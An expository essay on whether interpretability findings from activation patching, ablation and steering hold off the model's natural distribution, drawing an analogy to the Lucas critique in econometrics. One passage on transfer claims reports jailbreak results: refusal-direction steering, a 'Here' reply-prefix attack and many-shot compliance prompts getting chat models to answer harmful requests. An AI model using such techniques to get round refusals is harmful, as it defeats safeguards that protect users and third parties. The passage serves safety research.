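# Do interpretability findings survive when activation interventions leave the model's natural distribution?

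## Activation interventions and the natural distribution

In an activation intervention, a researcher alters some of the numbers inside a neural network as it processes an input, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. Such experiments supply much of the evidence in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. As in any controlled experiment, if altering one part changes the output, that part can influence the output. But the altered numbers are often ones the network would never have produced by itself. The network's response to them may have little to do with how it handles ordinary inputs, and an explanation based on such responses may fail when someone relies on it. Economists have similarly debated whether a relationship estimated under one policy still holds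 after the policy changes.

### Layers, the residual stream and activations

Most of this work concerns transformer language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position alone. Both blocks take their input from a running vector, called the residual stream, and add their result back to it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. A last step turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

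An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at a given layer and token position. In OpenAI's GPT-2-XL, a residual-stream activation has 1,600 coordinates. No single coordinate is special, because the layers take from the stream and add to it through linear maps. Elhage and colleagues noted that rotating all those maps together would give a model with the same behaviour. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions and subspaces as well as in individual coordinates.

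Researchers in this literature often use two tools to find such directions. A probe is a separate, usually small model trained to predict some property of the input from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, it does not guarantee that the information affects the network's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a pair of small networks. One turns an activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and the other rebuilds the activation from that list. The rebuilt activation never matches the original perfectly, so putting it back into the model is itself an intervention.

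### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt, the source, and stores its activations. Next comes the second prompt, the target, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored one:

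h′ = hₛ

Here h′ is the activation after the intervention and hₛ is the activation from the source run. The later layers then compute as usual, and the researcher records how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris" before repeating the intervention at the next place in the network. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the experiment identifies only the parts of the network that process the difference between the two landmarks.

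The direction of copying also affects what the experiment tests. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs it. If an output requires two components together, restoring only one doesn't restore the output, but corrupting either one breaks it.

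Ablation tries to remove a component's contribution. The researcher replaces the activation with a value that carries no information about the current input:

h′ = a

Zero ablation sets a to zero, mean ablation sets it to the component's average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to the component's value on another input drawn at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways such a replacement can hurt performance. It deletes information that later layers needed, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers by inserting information that conflicts with the untouched components in a way that no training input did.

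To see how much spoofing matters, Li and Janson searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced a component's output. They tested GPT-2 small on a task where it has to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. The best constant deletes as much information about the input as the other ablations do, so their excess damage comes from spoofing. On this task, spoofing accounted for most of the damage from the usual ablations.

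Steering adds a vector to the activation in order to change behaviour:

h′ = h + αv

The steering vector v gives the direction and the number α gives the strength. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) obtained v by running a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one activation from the other. Other researchers average the activations over many prompts of each kind and take the difference of the means. The formula does not keep the modified activation h′ near values that the network ordinarily produces, and researchers can make α as large as they like.

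### Swapping a subspace

A full patch moves everything that an activation encodes. To test a claim about a single variable, a researcher has to move that variable and leave the rest in place. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, does so by rotating the activations, swapping some of the rotated coordinates, and rotating back:

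h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rhₜ + DRhₛ]

The vectors hₜ and hₛ are the activations from the target and source runs, R is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects the coordinates to swap. The researcher begins with a hypothesis, written as a small algorithm with named intermediate variables. For each pair of inputs the algorithm predicts the output that should follow if one variable took its value from the source. An optimiser then adjusts R, with the network's own weights frozen, until swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps in which they do:

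IIA = (number of swaps with the predicted output) / (number of swaps tried)

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees. The network adds them, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. Its activations on the four possible inputs are:

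| Input | Hidden neurons | Result | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −1.80 | false |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | −0.52 | false |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |

If the first neuron carries the first input, copying its value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) should give "true". Instead, the swap gives (0.60, 0.94), a result of −0.26, and "false". If the researcher undoes the 20-degree rotation before swapping, the same swap gives (0.60, 1.28) and "true", and every other swap also gives the predicted output. The network did encode the first input, but across both neurons. The pair of values from the failed swap appears nowhere in the table, while the pair from the successful swap matches a row exactly.

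### What counts as natural

A network's natural distribution is the distribution of activations it produces on a stated set of inputs without intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use the term "divergence" for how far intervened activations depart from this distribution. They measured it for several common intervention methods in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

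Whether an activation is natural depends on the stated set of inputs. In the two-neuron network, (0.60, 0.94) is unnatural only because the inputs are all zeros and ones. If fractions were allowed, the input (0.88, 0.68) would produce it. The narrowest choice is a single input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies the word "counterfactual" to any activation that a component would not take on the given input, and by that standard every intervention that changes anything is unnatural. The widest choice is every possible prompt. Most experiments use something in between, such as the prompts of one benchmark, and the choice affects the intervention itself. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing a component with its mean over a set of prompts removes the information that varies across the set but keeps whatever all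 the prompts have in common.

An activation can be unnatural even when each of its coordinates looks ordinary. For example, suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.95, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A researcher holds the first at 1 and patches in a value of −1 for the second, taken from another run. Each value is one standard deviation from its mean, so checking each coordinate separately would reveal nothing odd. But the pair (1, −1) is about 290 million times less likely than the common pair (1, 1), and no realistic sample of natural runs would contain it. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built test cases on this pattern in language models, with 128 neurons that each stay within their normal range while their combination is abnormal.

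In this example, the natural pairs cluster around a straight line. Researchers think that the natural activations of real networks lie near a curved region, called the activation manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the full space. A straight steering path between two points on the manifold can therefore leave it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes this for the days of the week, where the line from one day to another cuts through the interior of the manifold.

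### Unreachable and improbable activations

Papers on this subject often don't distinguish between an activation that no prompt produces exactly and one that is very improbable under the natural distribution.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that a steered activation almost surely doesn't exactly match any activation that a prompt can produce at the same place in the network. A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the set of all prompts is countable, and so is the set of activations they produce at any given place in the network. A countable set has zero volume in a space of real-valued vectors, and an activation moved by a steering vector has zero probability of landing exactly on another point in the set. The proof covers random vectors and vectors computed as a difference of means. Even a vector built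 to match another prompt's activation at one token position almost surely fails to match at the next.

The proof extends a theorem from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different prompts almost surely give different activations. That paper also reports experiments on prompts that differed only in punctuation and led to the same answer. For translation prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between such activations at the last layer was 4.2, so two natural runs can give the same answer with different activations.

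Checking whether any prompt could produce exactly the same activations is therefore a poor way to tell whether an intervention misleads. Steering with a strength of one millionth also produces an activation that no prompt could, yet it would hardly ever change an output. Most full patches also create states that no prompt could produce. In the Louvre example, suppose the researcher copies the activation at the landmark's name. Only a prompt that begins with "The Louvre" could produce the copied activation, but only one that begins with "The Colosseum" could produce the remaining activations at "is in", so no prompt produces the combined state.

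For interpretability, an activation is off-distribution if it is very improbable under the natural distribution. Improbability is a matter of degree and depends on the chosen inputs. An activation that no input can produce may still lie close to many natural ones, while a string of gibberish can produce an activation that is extremely improbable on ordinary text. Mishra and colleagues leave to future work the question of how close steered activations come to natural ones, but their experiments on three models of about a billion parameters or fewer offer a hint. When they searched for the natural token whose activation was nearest to each steered one, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which led to the ordinary response without steering, so the nearest natural activation was a poor guide to the steered behaviour.

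### Effect, natural-mechanism and transfer claims

Researchers use successful interventions to support claims that vary widely in scope, and whether each one survives off-distribution activations is a separate question.

An effect claim is a claim that a particular intervention changes the output in the cases tested. Turner and colleagues added a "weddings" vector to GPT-2-XL and counted completions with wedding-related words. Steering at the best layer raised the share from about 2% to over 90%. That result holds however far the activations were from the model's natural distribution. Turner and colleagues also hoped steering could produce outputs that prompts can't, such as prose both eloquent and mathematical from a model whose training text never combined the two.

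A natural-mechanism claim is that the network uses the identified part when nobody intervenes. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. DAS found subspaces for the two intermediate judgements with an IIA of 100%, compared with 60% for a search over groups of neurons. They concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) states the general inference that a high IIA means the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

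A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is not enough to show that a network has learned an algorithm. As a check, Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search (DAS) on networks with random weights, which had learned no algorithm and performed the task at chance. DAS did not raise IIA in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. Off-distribution swaps can also mislead by acting through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Steering is more prone to this problem than swapping between natural runs. *Causal Abstraction* gives the example of a hidden vector that has the same value on every input. Swapping it between runs changes nothing, whereas steering can push it to a new value and change the output. Researchers may learn from such an experiment how to control the network without learning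 how it reasons.

A transfer claim is that an explanation will hold on inputs or in settings other than those tested. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results don't show how a model behaves outside the prompt distribution used. In safety research, the claim is often that if removing one direction from a chat model's activations makes it comply with harmful requests, users might get the same result by prompting. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple attack that forces the reply to begin with "Here". On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, steering succeeded on 99% of harmful prompts and the "Here" attack on 93%. On a version with extra training against internal perturbations, steering still succeeded on 91% and the "Here" attack on none. Other prompts might still work on that version, but the steering result clearly did not predict how the "Here" attack would do.

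Prompting can also produce the same behaviour as steering without the same mechanism. Mishra and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before giving it a new harmful request. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered activations than they were with no examples.

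## The economic argument that estimated relationships change with policy

Transfer claims in economics are often about policy. An economist might fit an equation to twenty years of data, then use it to forecast the effects of a tax or an interest-rate rule that nobody used in those years. The forecast can be wrong even if the equation fits the old data almost perfectly, because the new policy can change the relationship the equation describes. Robert Lucas made the best-known version of this argument in the 1970s, but Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had worked out much of the logic by 1944.

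### Frisch and Haavelmo on autonomy

In 1938 the economist Jan Tinbergen presented equations that he had fitted to business-cycle data for the League of Nations, and he regarded them as a statistical test of business-cycle theories. Frisch replied in a memorandum, later published by Hendry and Morgan (1995) as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*, that the work was perhaps the most important recent advance in its field but did not test any theory. Tinbergen had more or less assumed that equations fitted to data are the same kind of thing as equations in a theory, but Frisch considered the connection between them "a very delicate one".

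Frisch called a system of equations autonomous if one equation can change without changing the others, as Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) explain in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*. He accused Tinbergen of having found only "coflux" relations, which Juselius (2012) describes in *Haavelmo's Probability Approach and the Cointegrated VAR* as relations that an economist can estimate by passively observing the whole system. A coflux relation may be autonomous, or it may be a by-product of several other relations that happened to hold at the time.

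Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, illustrated the difference with a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relationship between throttle position and top speed. That relationship may be all a driver needs, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it can break down as soon as any working part changes. If the clutch starts to slip, for example, the same throttle position gives a lower speed, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold. The car will also be slower uphill. Haavelmo said that the throttle relationship has very little autonomy, because it depends on many other relationships holding at the same time.

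Autonomy is a matter of degree. Haavelmo imagined all the structures that an economy might plausibly have, and called a relationship more autonomous if it holds in more of them. A relationship can therefore be autonomous with respect to some changes and not others. A relationship with little autonomy can still last for decades if nothing it depends on changes. Juselius describes an estimated relationship between the demand for money and interest rates that stayed the same from 1975 to 2003, except that its average level shifted during a major financial deregulation in 1983. She leaves open whether Frisch and Haavelmo would have called it autonomous.

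### Structural and reduced-form equations

A structural equation describes how one part of an economy behaves, and economists intend it to hold even if other parts change. A reduced-form equation comes from solving the structural equations together, and it expresses an outcome using only variables determined outside the system.

For example, suppose that buyers with income m demand a quantity q = m − p when the price is p, and that sellers supply q = p. The market clears when the two quantities are equal, which gives the reduced form:

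p = m/2 and q = m/2

As long as buyers and sellers behave in the same way, these equations correctly predict what a change in income will do. If income rises from 8 to 10, the price rises from 4 to 5. Now suppose that a new technique lets sellers supply three times as much at any price, so that q = 3p. The reduced form becomes:

p = m/4 and q = 3m/4

Although only the sellers' behaviour changed, both reduced-form equations are now different. At an income of 10, the old reduced form gives a price of 5, but the actual price is 2.5. An economist who knew the buyers' equation and the new technique could have predicted the new price, because the buyers' equation still holds.

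Data alone may not reveal the structural equations. In the old market, every observation has a price and a quantity equal to half of income. The true demand equation, q = m − p, fits these observations exactly, but so does q = 2m − 3p. Their predictions differ only after the supply changes, when the false equation gives a price of 3.33 at an income of 10. Frisch described this problem geometrically, as Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer (2011) recount in *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach*. Each equation in three variables is a plane, and the data lie along the line where two planes meet. Infinitely many planes pass through that line, so the data can't determine which two are the original ones. Random errors make the problem worse because they scatter the points slightly off the line, which makes the answer look definite.

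An economist therefore needs outside knowledge, such as the fact that buyers' income does not affect how much sellers offer at a given price. Haavelmo thought that no formal method could replace such knowledge, and he called constructing autonomous systems an art. An equation also does not become structural just because a theory contains it. Qin (2014), in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics*, criticises econometrics textbooks for treating theoretical models as correct structural models without question.

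Haavelmo also gave an example in which a change of policy reverses the effect that the data suggest. In his simplified economy, prices rise in proportion to the gap between what firms invest and what households save, because banks fill the gap with new credit. A higher interest rate narrows the gap, since it discourages investment and encourages saving. Suppose that for some years the banks protect themselves by raising the rate whenever there is a gap, and by raising it faster when the gap is larger. If the gap is g, then:

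rise in prices = k × g

rise in interest rate = c × g

rise in prices = (k/c) × rise in interest rate

Here k and c are positive constants. The last equation fits the data for those years and seems to imply that banks could push prices up by raising the rate. But if they set the rate above the level that balances saving and investment, prices would fall. The equation held only while the banks followed their old habit, so it was useless for predicting what would happen if they abandoned that habit.

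### Lucas on policy and expectations

By the early 1970s, economists were using large forecasting models to compare policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, which he wrote in 1973 and published in 1976, described the standard method with one equation:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

The state of the economy next year, yₜ₊₁, depends on its state this year, on policy and other outside influences xₜ, and on random shocks εₜ. Economists estimated the parameters θ from past data. To compare two policies, they put two series of future values for x into the equation and kept θ the same.

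Lucas objected that θ depends on the policy. The equations inside F summarise decisions, such as how much households save and how much firms invest. Those decisions depend on the incomes, prices and taxes that people expect, and reasonable expectations depend on the government's policy. When the policy changes, people revise their decision rules, and θ changes too. Better estimation doesn't solve this problem, because even the true θ under the old policy would be wrong under the new one.

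Econometricians before Lucas knew that policy could change the structure of an economy. Goutsmedt and colleagues trace the point to Jacob Marschak in 1953 and Tinbergen in 1956, who both thought such changes were uncommon. Lucas argued that they were systematic, because nearly every important economic decision involves some view of the future.

One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax policy affects investment, implicitly assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments trying to fight a recession make the credit temporary to give firms a reason to buy now.

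For example, in Lucas's model, a firm that buys a $100 machine with a 10% credit saves $10 today. At the 14% interest rate he used, that saving is worth $11.40 a year later. If the credit is permanent, new machines will be just as cheap next year. Lucas assumed that machines lose 15% of their value to wear each year, so the remaining 85% of the firm's machine will be worth $8.50 less than it would have been without a credit. The firm's net gain from the credit is only $2.90.

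Now suppose the credit lasts one year at a time, with an average gap of five years. A firm that buys while the credit is available gains the full $11.40, because the price of machines will be back to normal next year. In a year without the credit, firms have a reason to wait, because the one-in-five chance that it will return next year lowers the expected resale value of a machine bought now by $1.70. Switching the credit on therefore raises the net gain from buying by $13.10, about 4.5 times as much as under a permanent credit. In Lucas's model, the rise in investment is also about 4.5 times as large. In the extreme case, where firms expect the credit to alternate on and off every year, the ratio is about 7.

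These ratios come from a model in which firms adjust completely within a year, and Lucas thought that more realistic delays would reduce the 4.5 somewhat. The example also shows that the error can go either way, since the standard forecast here was too pessimistic about the policy.

### A worked example with inflation

Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, gives the Phillips curve as the classic case, a relationship in data from the 1950s and 1960s in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. Many economists took it to mean that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation.

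Lucas explained the relationship by what sellers can observe. A seller who sees the price of his own product rise doesn't know at first whether demand for it has gone up or whether all prices are rising. He produces more in case it is the former. If all prices are rising and he expected that, he has no reason to produce more. Output therefore depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected. With simple numbers:

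y = 0.5(π − πᵉ)

Here y is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend, π is inflation in percent, and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. Suppose that inflation has averaged 2 for many years, with some variation from year to year, and that people expect 2. Putting πᵉ = 2 into the equation gives:

y = −1 + 0.5π

An economist who plots output against inflation for these years will find that every point lies exactly on this line. Expected inflation doesn't appear in the line's equation because it never varied, so its effect is included in the intercept, −1.

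Suppose the government now raises average inflation to 6. The fitted line gives y = −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2, so the economist predicts that output will settle 2% above trend. Once people see that inflation averages 6, they come to expect 6, and average output is 0.5(6 − 6) = 0. The data under the new policy lie on a different line:

y = −3 + 0.5π

| Case | Inflation | Expected inflation | Old line's prediction | Actual output |
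|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average year, old policy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One-off surprise, old policy | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average year, new policy | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Low-inflation year, new policy | 4 | 6 | 1 | −1 |

This change of policy shifts the intercept but not the slope. One extra point of inflation in a single year, with expectations unchanged, still adds half a point of output. The old line also predicts the effect of a one-off surprise correctly. If inflation jumps to 6 while people expect 2, output rises to 2. The line fails only when the government tries to make the surprise a regular policy.

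The slope would change too if the new policy made inflation more erratic. In Lucas's model, the slope is the sellers' responsiveness to the relative price of their product, multiplied by the share of surprise price movements that comes from relative prices. If the responsiveness is 1 and relative prices and the general price level have equal variance, the share is one half and the slope is 0.5. If the variance of the general price level triples, the share falls to one quarter. The slope falls to 0.25 as sellers learn that a higher price usually just means inflation.

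### How far the argument reaches

The inflation example shows that an equation can fit well under one policy and fail under another. The old line fits its data perfectly, but its prediction for average output under the new policy is wrong by 2 points. More years of data under the old policy would not have helped, because expected inflation would have been 2 in all of them.

The argument does not prove that every fitted relationship fails when policy changes. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models", but a structure can change in one coefficient and not in another, as the slope and intercept do here. Lucas expected sellers' responsiveness to relative prices to be fairly stable over time and between economies at a similar level of development. He also accepted that Hall and Jorgenson's method gives the right forecast when firms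 believe that a tax credit is permanent.

The argument also doesn't determine how large the error will be. If people in the inflation example raised their expectations only from 2 to 3, average output would settle at 1.5, and the old line's prediction of 2 would be fairly close. How far expectations move is an empirical question, and economists later tried to measure such shifts. Some argued that expectations hardly shift after a modest intervention, meaning one too small by past standards to change people's beliefs about the policy regime.

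The case of partial adjustment also shows that the critique doesn't require people to forecast perfectly. Goutsmedt and colleagues point out that it doesn't depend on rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts match the true probabilities, although economists often associate the two. They describe that assumption as one possible solution to the problem. Haavelmo's version doesn't need expectations at all, since a car has none, so the argument could still be relevant to a neural network even if the network has no expectations.

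Lucas thought the problem mattered much less for short-term forecasting, because people usually change their decision rules slowly and forecasters can keep adjusting their equations. One exception is when a government announces a temporary income-tax surcharge. Households immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income because they expect it to recover. For choosing between policies, he proposed estimating how θ varies with the policy rule. He thought this could work for rules that the public knows and understands, but not for a series of unannounced decisions, because an economist can't predict how people will respond to a policy without knowing what they think the policy is.

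## How economists tested the argument and limited it

Lucas showed that a fitted equation can change when policy changes, but not how much real equations had changed. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, describe how Keynesian economists treated this as an empirical question in the 1970s and 1980s. Lucas agreed, writing with Thomas Sargent in 1981 that whether a particular model is structural is an empirical matter (quoted in Rudebusch, 2002, *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*).

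### A test for invariance

Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced superexogeneity, the concept behind the standard test, in 1983. A policy variable is superexogenous for an equation if an economist can estimate the equation's parameters without also modelling how the government sets policy, and if those parameters stay the same when the government starts to set policy differently. Lucas argued that the parameters usually change.

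Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, give a version of his argument that is small enough to test by hand. People choose y according to the value of the policy variable x that they expect next period, and x follows a simple rule:

yₜ₊₁ = γ × (expected xₜ₊₁) + error

xₜ = λxₜ₋₁ + error

Anyone who knows the rule expects xₜ₊₁ to be λxₜ. An economist who fits y to past values of x therefore finds:

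yₜ₊₁ = θxₜ + error, with θ = λγ

Suppose γ is 2 and λ is 0.5, so θ is 1. If the government makes its policy more persistent and λ rises to 0.9, θ rises to 1.8. The test for such a change has four steps:

1. Fit an equation for the policy variable, here the one with λ.
2. Look for dates at which that equation changes. If there is one, define a variable D that is 0 before the date and 1 after it.
3. Add D to the equation of interest, both alone and multiplied by the policy variable: yₜ₊₁ = θxₜ + aDₜ + bDₜxₜ + error.
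4. Test whether a and b are both zero.

In this example b is 0.8, so with enough data the test will show that x is not superexogenous. But if people react only to the current value of x and never try to work out the rule, b is zero and the fitted equation still holds after the policy changes. Marcellino and Salmon argue that we can't tell from theory alone which kind of behaviour is more common.

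The test requires data from a period in which policy changed. If the economist finds no break in the second step, there is nothing to add in the third, and even a long record of good fit is not evidence of invariance. A successful test is evidence of invariance only under the kinds of policy change that have already happened.

### The dispute over the results

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, built a database of every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded the evidence each gave. They found virtually none that supported the critique. They also applied the superexogeneity test to the demand for money in the United Kingdom, and the result counted against the critique. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a meta-analysis, found some apparent support in the literature, but this disappeared when it discounted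 models with questionable specifications.

These results are good evidence of invariance only if the test had high power, meaning a high probability of detecting a real change. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, examined its power by running the test on artificial data from an economy in which the critique was true.

An earlier version in Lindé's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Effects of Fiscal and Monetary Policy* (1999), describes the set-up. Households in the model have rational expectations, and the central bank adjusts money growth in response to output and inflation. Lindé estimated the bank's rule separately for the years in which Arthur Burns, Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan chaired the US Federal Reserve. Switching from one rule to another changed the model economy's behaviour by a statistically significant amount. He then applied the superexogeneity test to the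 model's money demand and consumption equations, the two relationships that most earlier studies had tested, and the test failed to detect the change far too often. The studies in Ericsson and Irons's survey could therefore have found no evidence for the critique even if it mattered.

Rudebusch instead suggested that the changes were real but small. He started from several studies that had found that the Federal Reserve changed its behaviour around 1980. By one estimate, it raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1.53 points from 1987 to 1997. Yet forecasting equations fitted to data from the whole period often looked stable.

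Rudebusch simulated economies in which people looked ahead to different degrees, using three pairs of estimated policy rules. For each combination of model and rules, he drew 5,000 samples, each with 120 quarters under an early rule and 120 under a later one. He adjusted some of the rules because an economy with rational expectations is unstable if the central bank raises rates by less than the rise in inflation. He then fitted equations without expectations terms to the simulated data and tested whether their coefficients differed between the two halves.

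Rudebusch set the test to give a false alarm in 5% of samples when nothing had changed. In the 18 cases in which people looked ahead and the equations had changed, the median detection rate was 6% and the highest was 15.8%. Detection should have been easier than usual, because the test used the exact date of the policy change and 60 years of data.

These rates alone could be further evidence of low power, so Rudebusch also compared the fitted coefficients. One of his measures was the sum of the coefficients on past inflation in the inflation equation, which describes how persistent inflation is. Across the six rules, this sum varied most in a strongly forward-looking model, where it ranged from 0.72 to 0.90.

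Rudebusch called this variation modest, but it could matter for some forecasts. If output stayed fixed, the effect of a constant upward push on inflation would eventually grow to 10 times its initial size with a sum of 0.90, but only 3.6 times with a sum of 0.72. Rudebusch's simulations, which let output and interest rates respond as well, are better evidence for his conclusion because the paths after a shock differed little between rules.

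The result also depended on how strongly interest rates affect output. When Rudebusch roughly doubled that effect, from 0.09 to 0.2, the highest detection rate rose to 45.4%. He considered 0.2 fairly extreme given the estimates, but acknowledged that many economists believe the estimates are too low.

Rudebusch objected that Lindé's model economy did not reproduce real business cycles well and that its central bank targeted the money supply. In *Monetary Policy Analysis in Backward-Looking Models*, Lindé used a similar model economy to test the kind of forecasting equations Rudebusch studied, and found them considerably unstable, both statistically and economically. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which model economy is more like the real one. Lubik and Surico also blamed the earlier null results on weaknesses in the statistical tests, and concluded that the critique did matter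 for the US policy shift of the early 1980s. The many studies that found no effect are weak evidence that equations are invariant in general, but Rudebusch's simulations make it plausible that some changed little under the policies the United States actually tried.

### Sims's objection

Christopher Sims objected in 1982 to the way Lucas had framed the problem. In Lucas's examples, people believe that the current policy rule is permanent, and when the government changes it, they believe that the new one is permanent too. But people who have seen policy change know that it can change again. If they have rational expectations, they should already allow for that, and most of what a government does will be something they had considered possible.

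The inflation example from the previous section can show the difference. Output there depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected, y = 0.5(π − πᵉ). Suppose that each year the government chooses inflation of either 2 or 6, with equal probability, and that nobody can predict the choice. People expect 4 every year, so the data lie on one line:

y = −2 + 0.5π

An adviser who uses this line to predict the effect of choosing 6 next year will correctly forecast output 1% above trend. That choice is a policy change in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't alter anyone's beliefs about how the government behaves. Choosing 6 every year would eventually change those beliefs, as in the original example.

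Kocherlakota (2018), in *Practical Policy Evaluation*, turned Sims's idea into a theorem about a policymaker who makes one decision in a long series, such as whether to raise interest rates by a quarter of a point. The policymaker's private reasons for each decision vary enough that any choice is possible, so no single choice leads the public to revise its view of the policymaker's overall strategy. If those reasons affect the economy only through the decision itself, past decisions work like experiments. With enough data, the policymaker can then use a regression to find the best decision, without a model of why people respond as they do.

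The theorem does not cover a lasting change of strategy, and Kocherlakota does not dispute that such a change needs a different kind of model. He argues that policymakers rarely face that choice. The second assumption is also hard to satisfy in practice. If a central bank raised rates in the past because it had private information that inflation was coming, a regression would mix the effects of the rate rise with those of the inflation.

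### Modest interventions

Sims's objection raises a practical question: how can an adviser tell whether a proposed action will look like more of the same or like a new regime? Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, proposed a way to measure this. In their theoretical model, policy switches at random between a regime of low money growth and one of high money growth. People can't observe the regime, so they infer it from past money growth using Bayes' rule. An intervention then has two kinds of effect:

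total effect = direct effect + expectations-formation effect

The direct effect is what would happen if people's beliefs about the regime stayed fixed. The expectations-formation effect is the additional change because people revise those beliefs. A model fitted to data from a single regime captures only the direct effect, so its forecasts are reliable when the expectations-formation effect is small.

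An adviser with such a model can't calculate the expectations-formation effect, but can check whether the direct effect would be unusual by historical standards. Leeper and Zha treat policy as a regular response to the economy plus a random surprise each month. If Cₛ is the effect of one typical surprise s months later, their statistic for an intervention over K months is:

η* = (direct effect after K months) / √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C²ₖ₋₁)

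The denominator is the standard deviation of the combined effect of K ordinary surprises. Leeper and Zha's 2002 draft defines an intervention as modest if η* lies between −2 and 2. The published version requires η* not to come close to either limit.

The statistic accounts for persistence, which a month-by-month check would miss. For example, suppose each surprise has the same permanent effect on prices. Ordinary surprises partly cancel out, so the combined effect of 48 of them has a standard deviation of √48, or about 6.9, times the effect of one typical surprise. Now suppose a central bank deliberately makes 48 surprises in the same direction, each two-thirds of the typical size. None is unusual alone, but their combined effect is 32 times that of one typical surprise. This is 4.6 standard deviations, far outside the normal range.

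Leeper and Zha simulated several interventions and measured their effects on output after four years. Both columns of results are in standard deviations of the direct effect, so the third column is η*:

| Monthly surprises | Alternative regime | Direct effect | Expectations-formation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 of typical size for 48 months | Very different, lasts 10 years | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 8 times typical size for 4 months | Very different, lasts 10 years | 0.22 | −0.17 |
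| 1/3 of typical size for 48 months | Very different, lasts 10 years | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 2/3 of typical size for 48 months | Very different, lasts 1 year | 3.45 | −1.20 |
| 2/3 of typical size for 48 months | Fairly similar | 3.32 | −0.06 |

In the first case, the probability that people assigned to the original regime fell from 98% to 4%, and the change in beliefs cancelled the whole direct effect on output. The second intervention had the same total size but lasted only four months. People briefly became almost certain that the regime had changed, then returned to their original view when the surprises stopped. A forecast that ignored beliefs would have been unreliable for the first few months and fairly accurate by the fourth year. Leeper and Zha concluded that a small, persistent intervention is more likely to undermine a model than a large, brief one.

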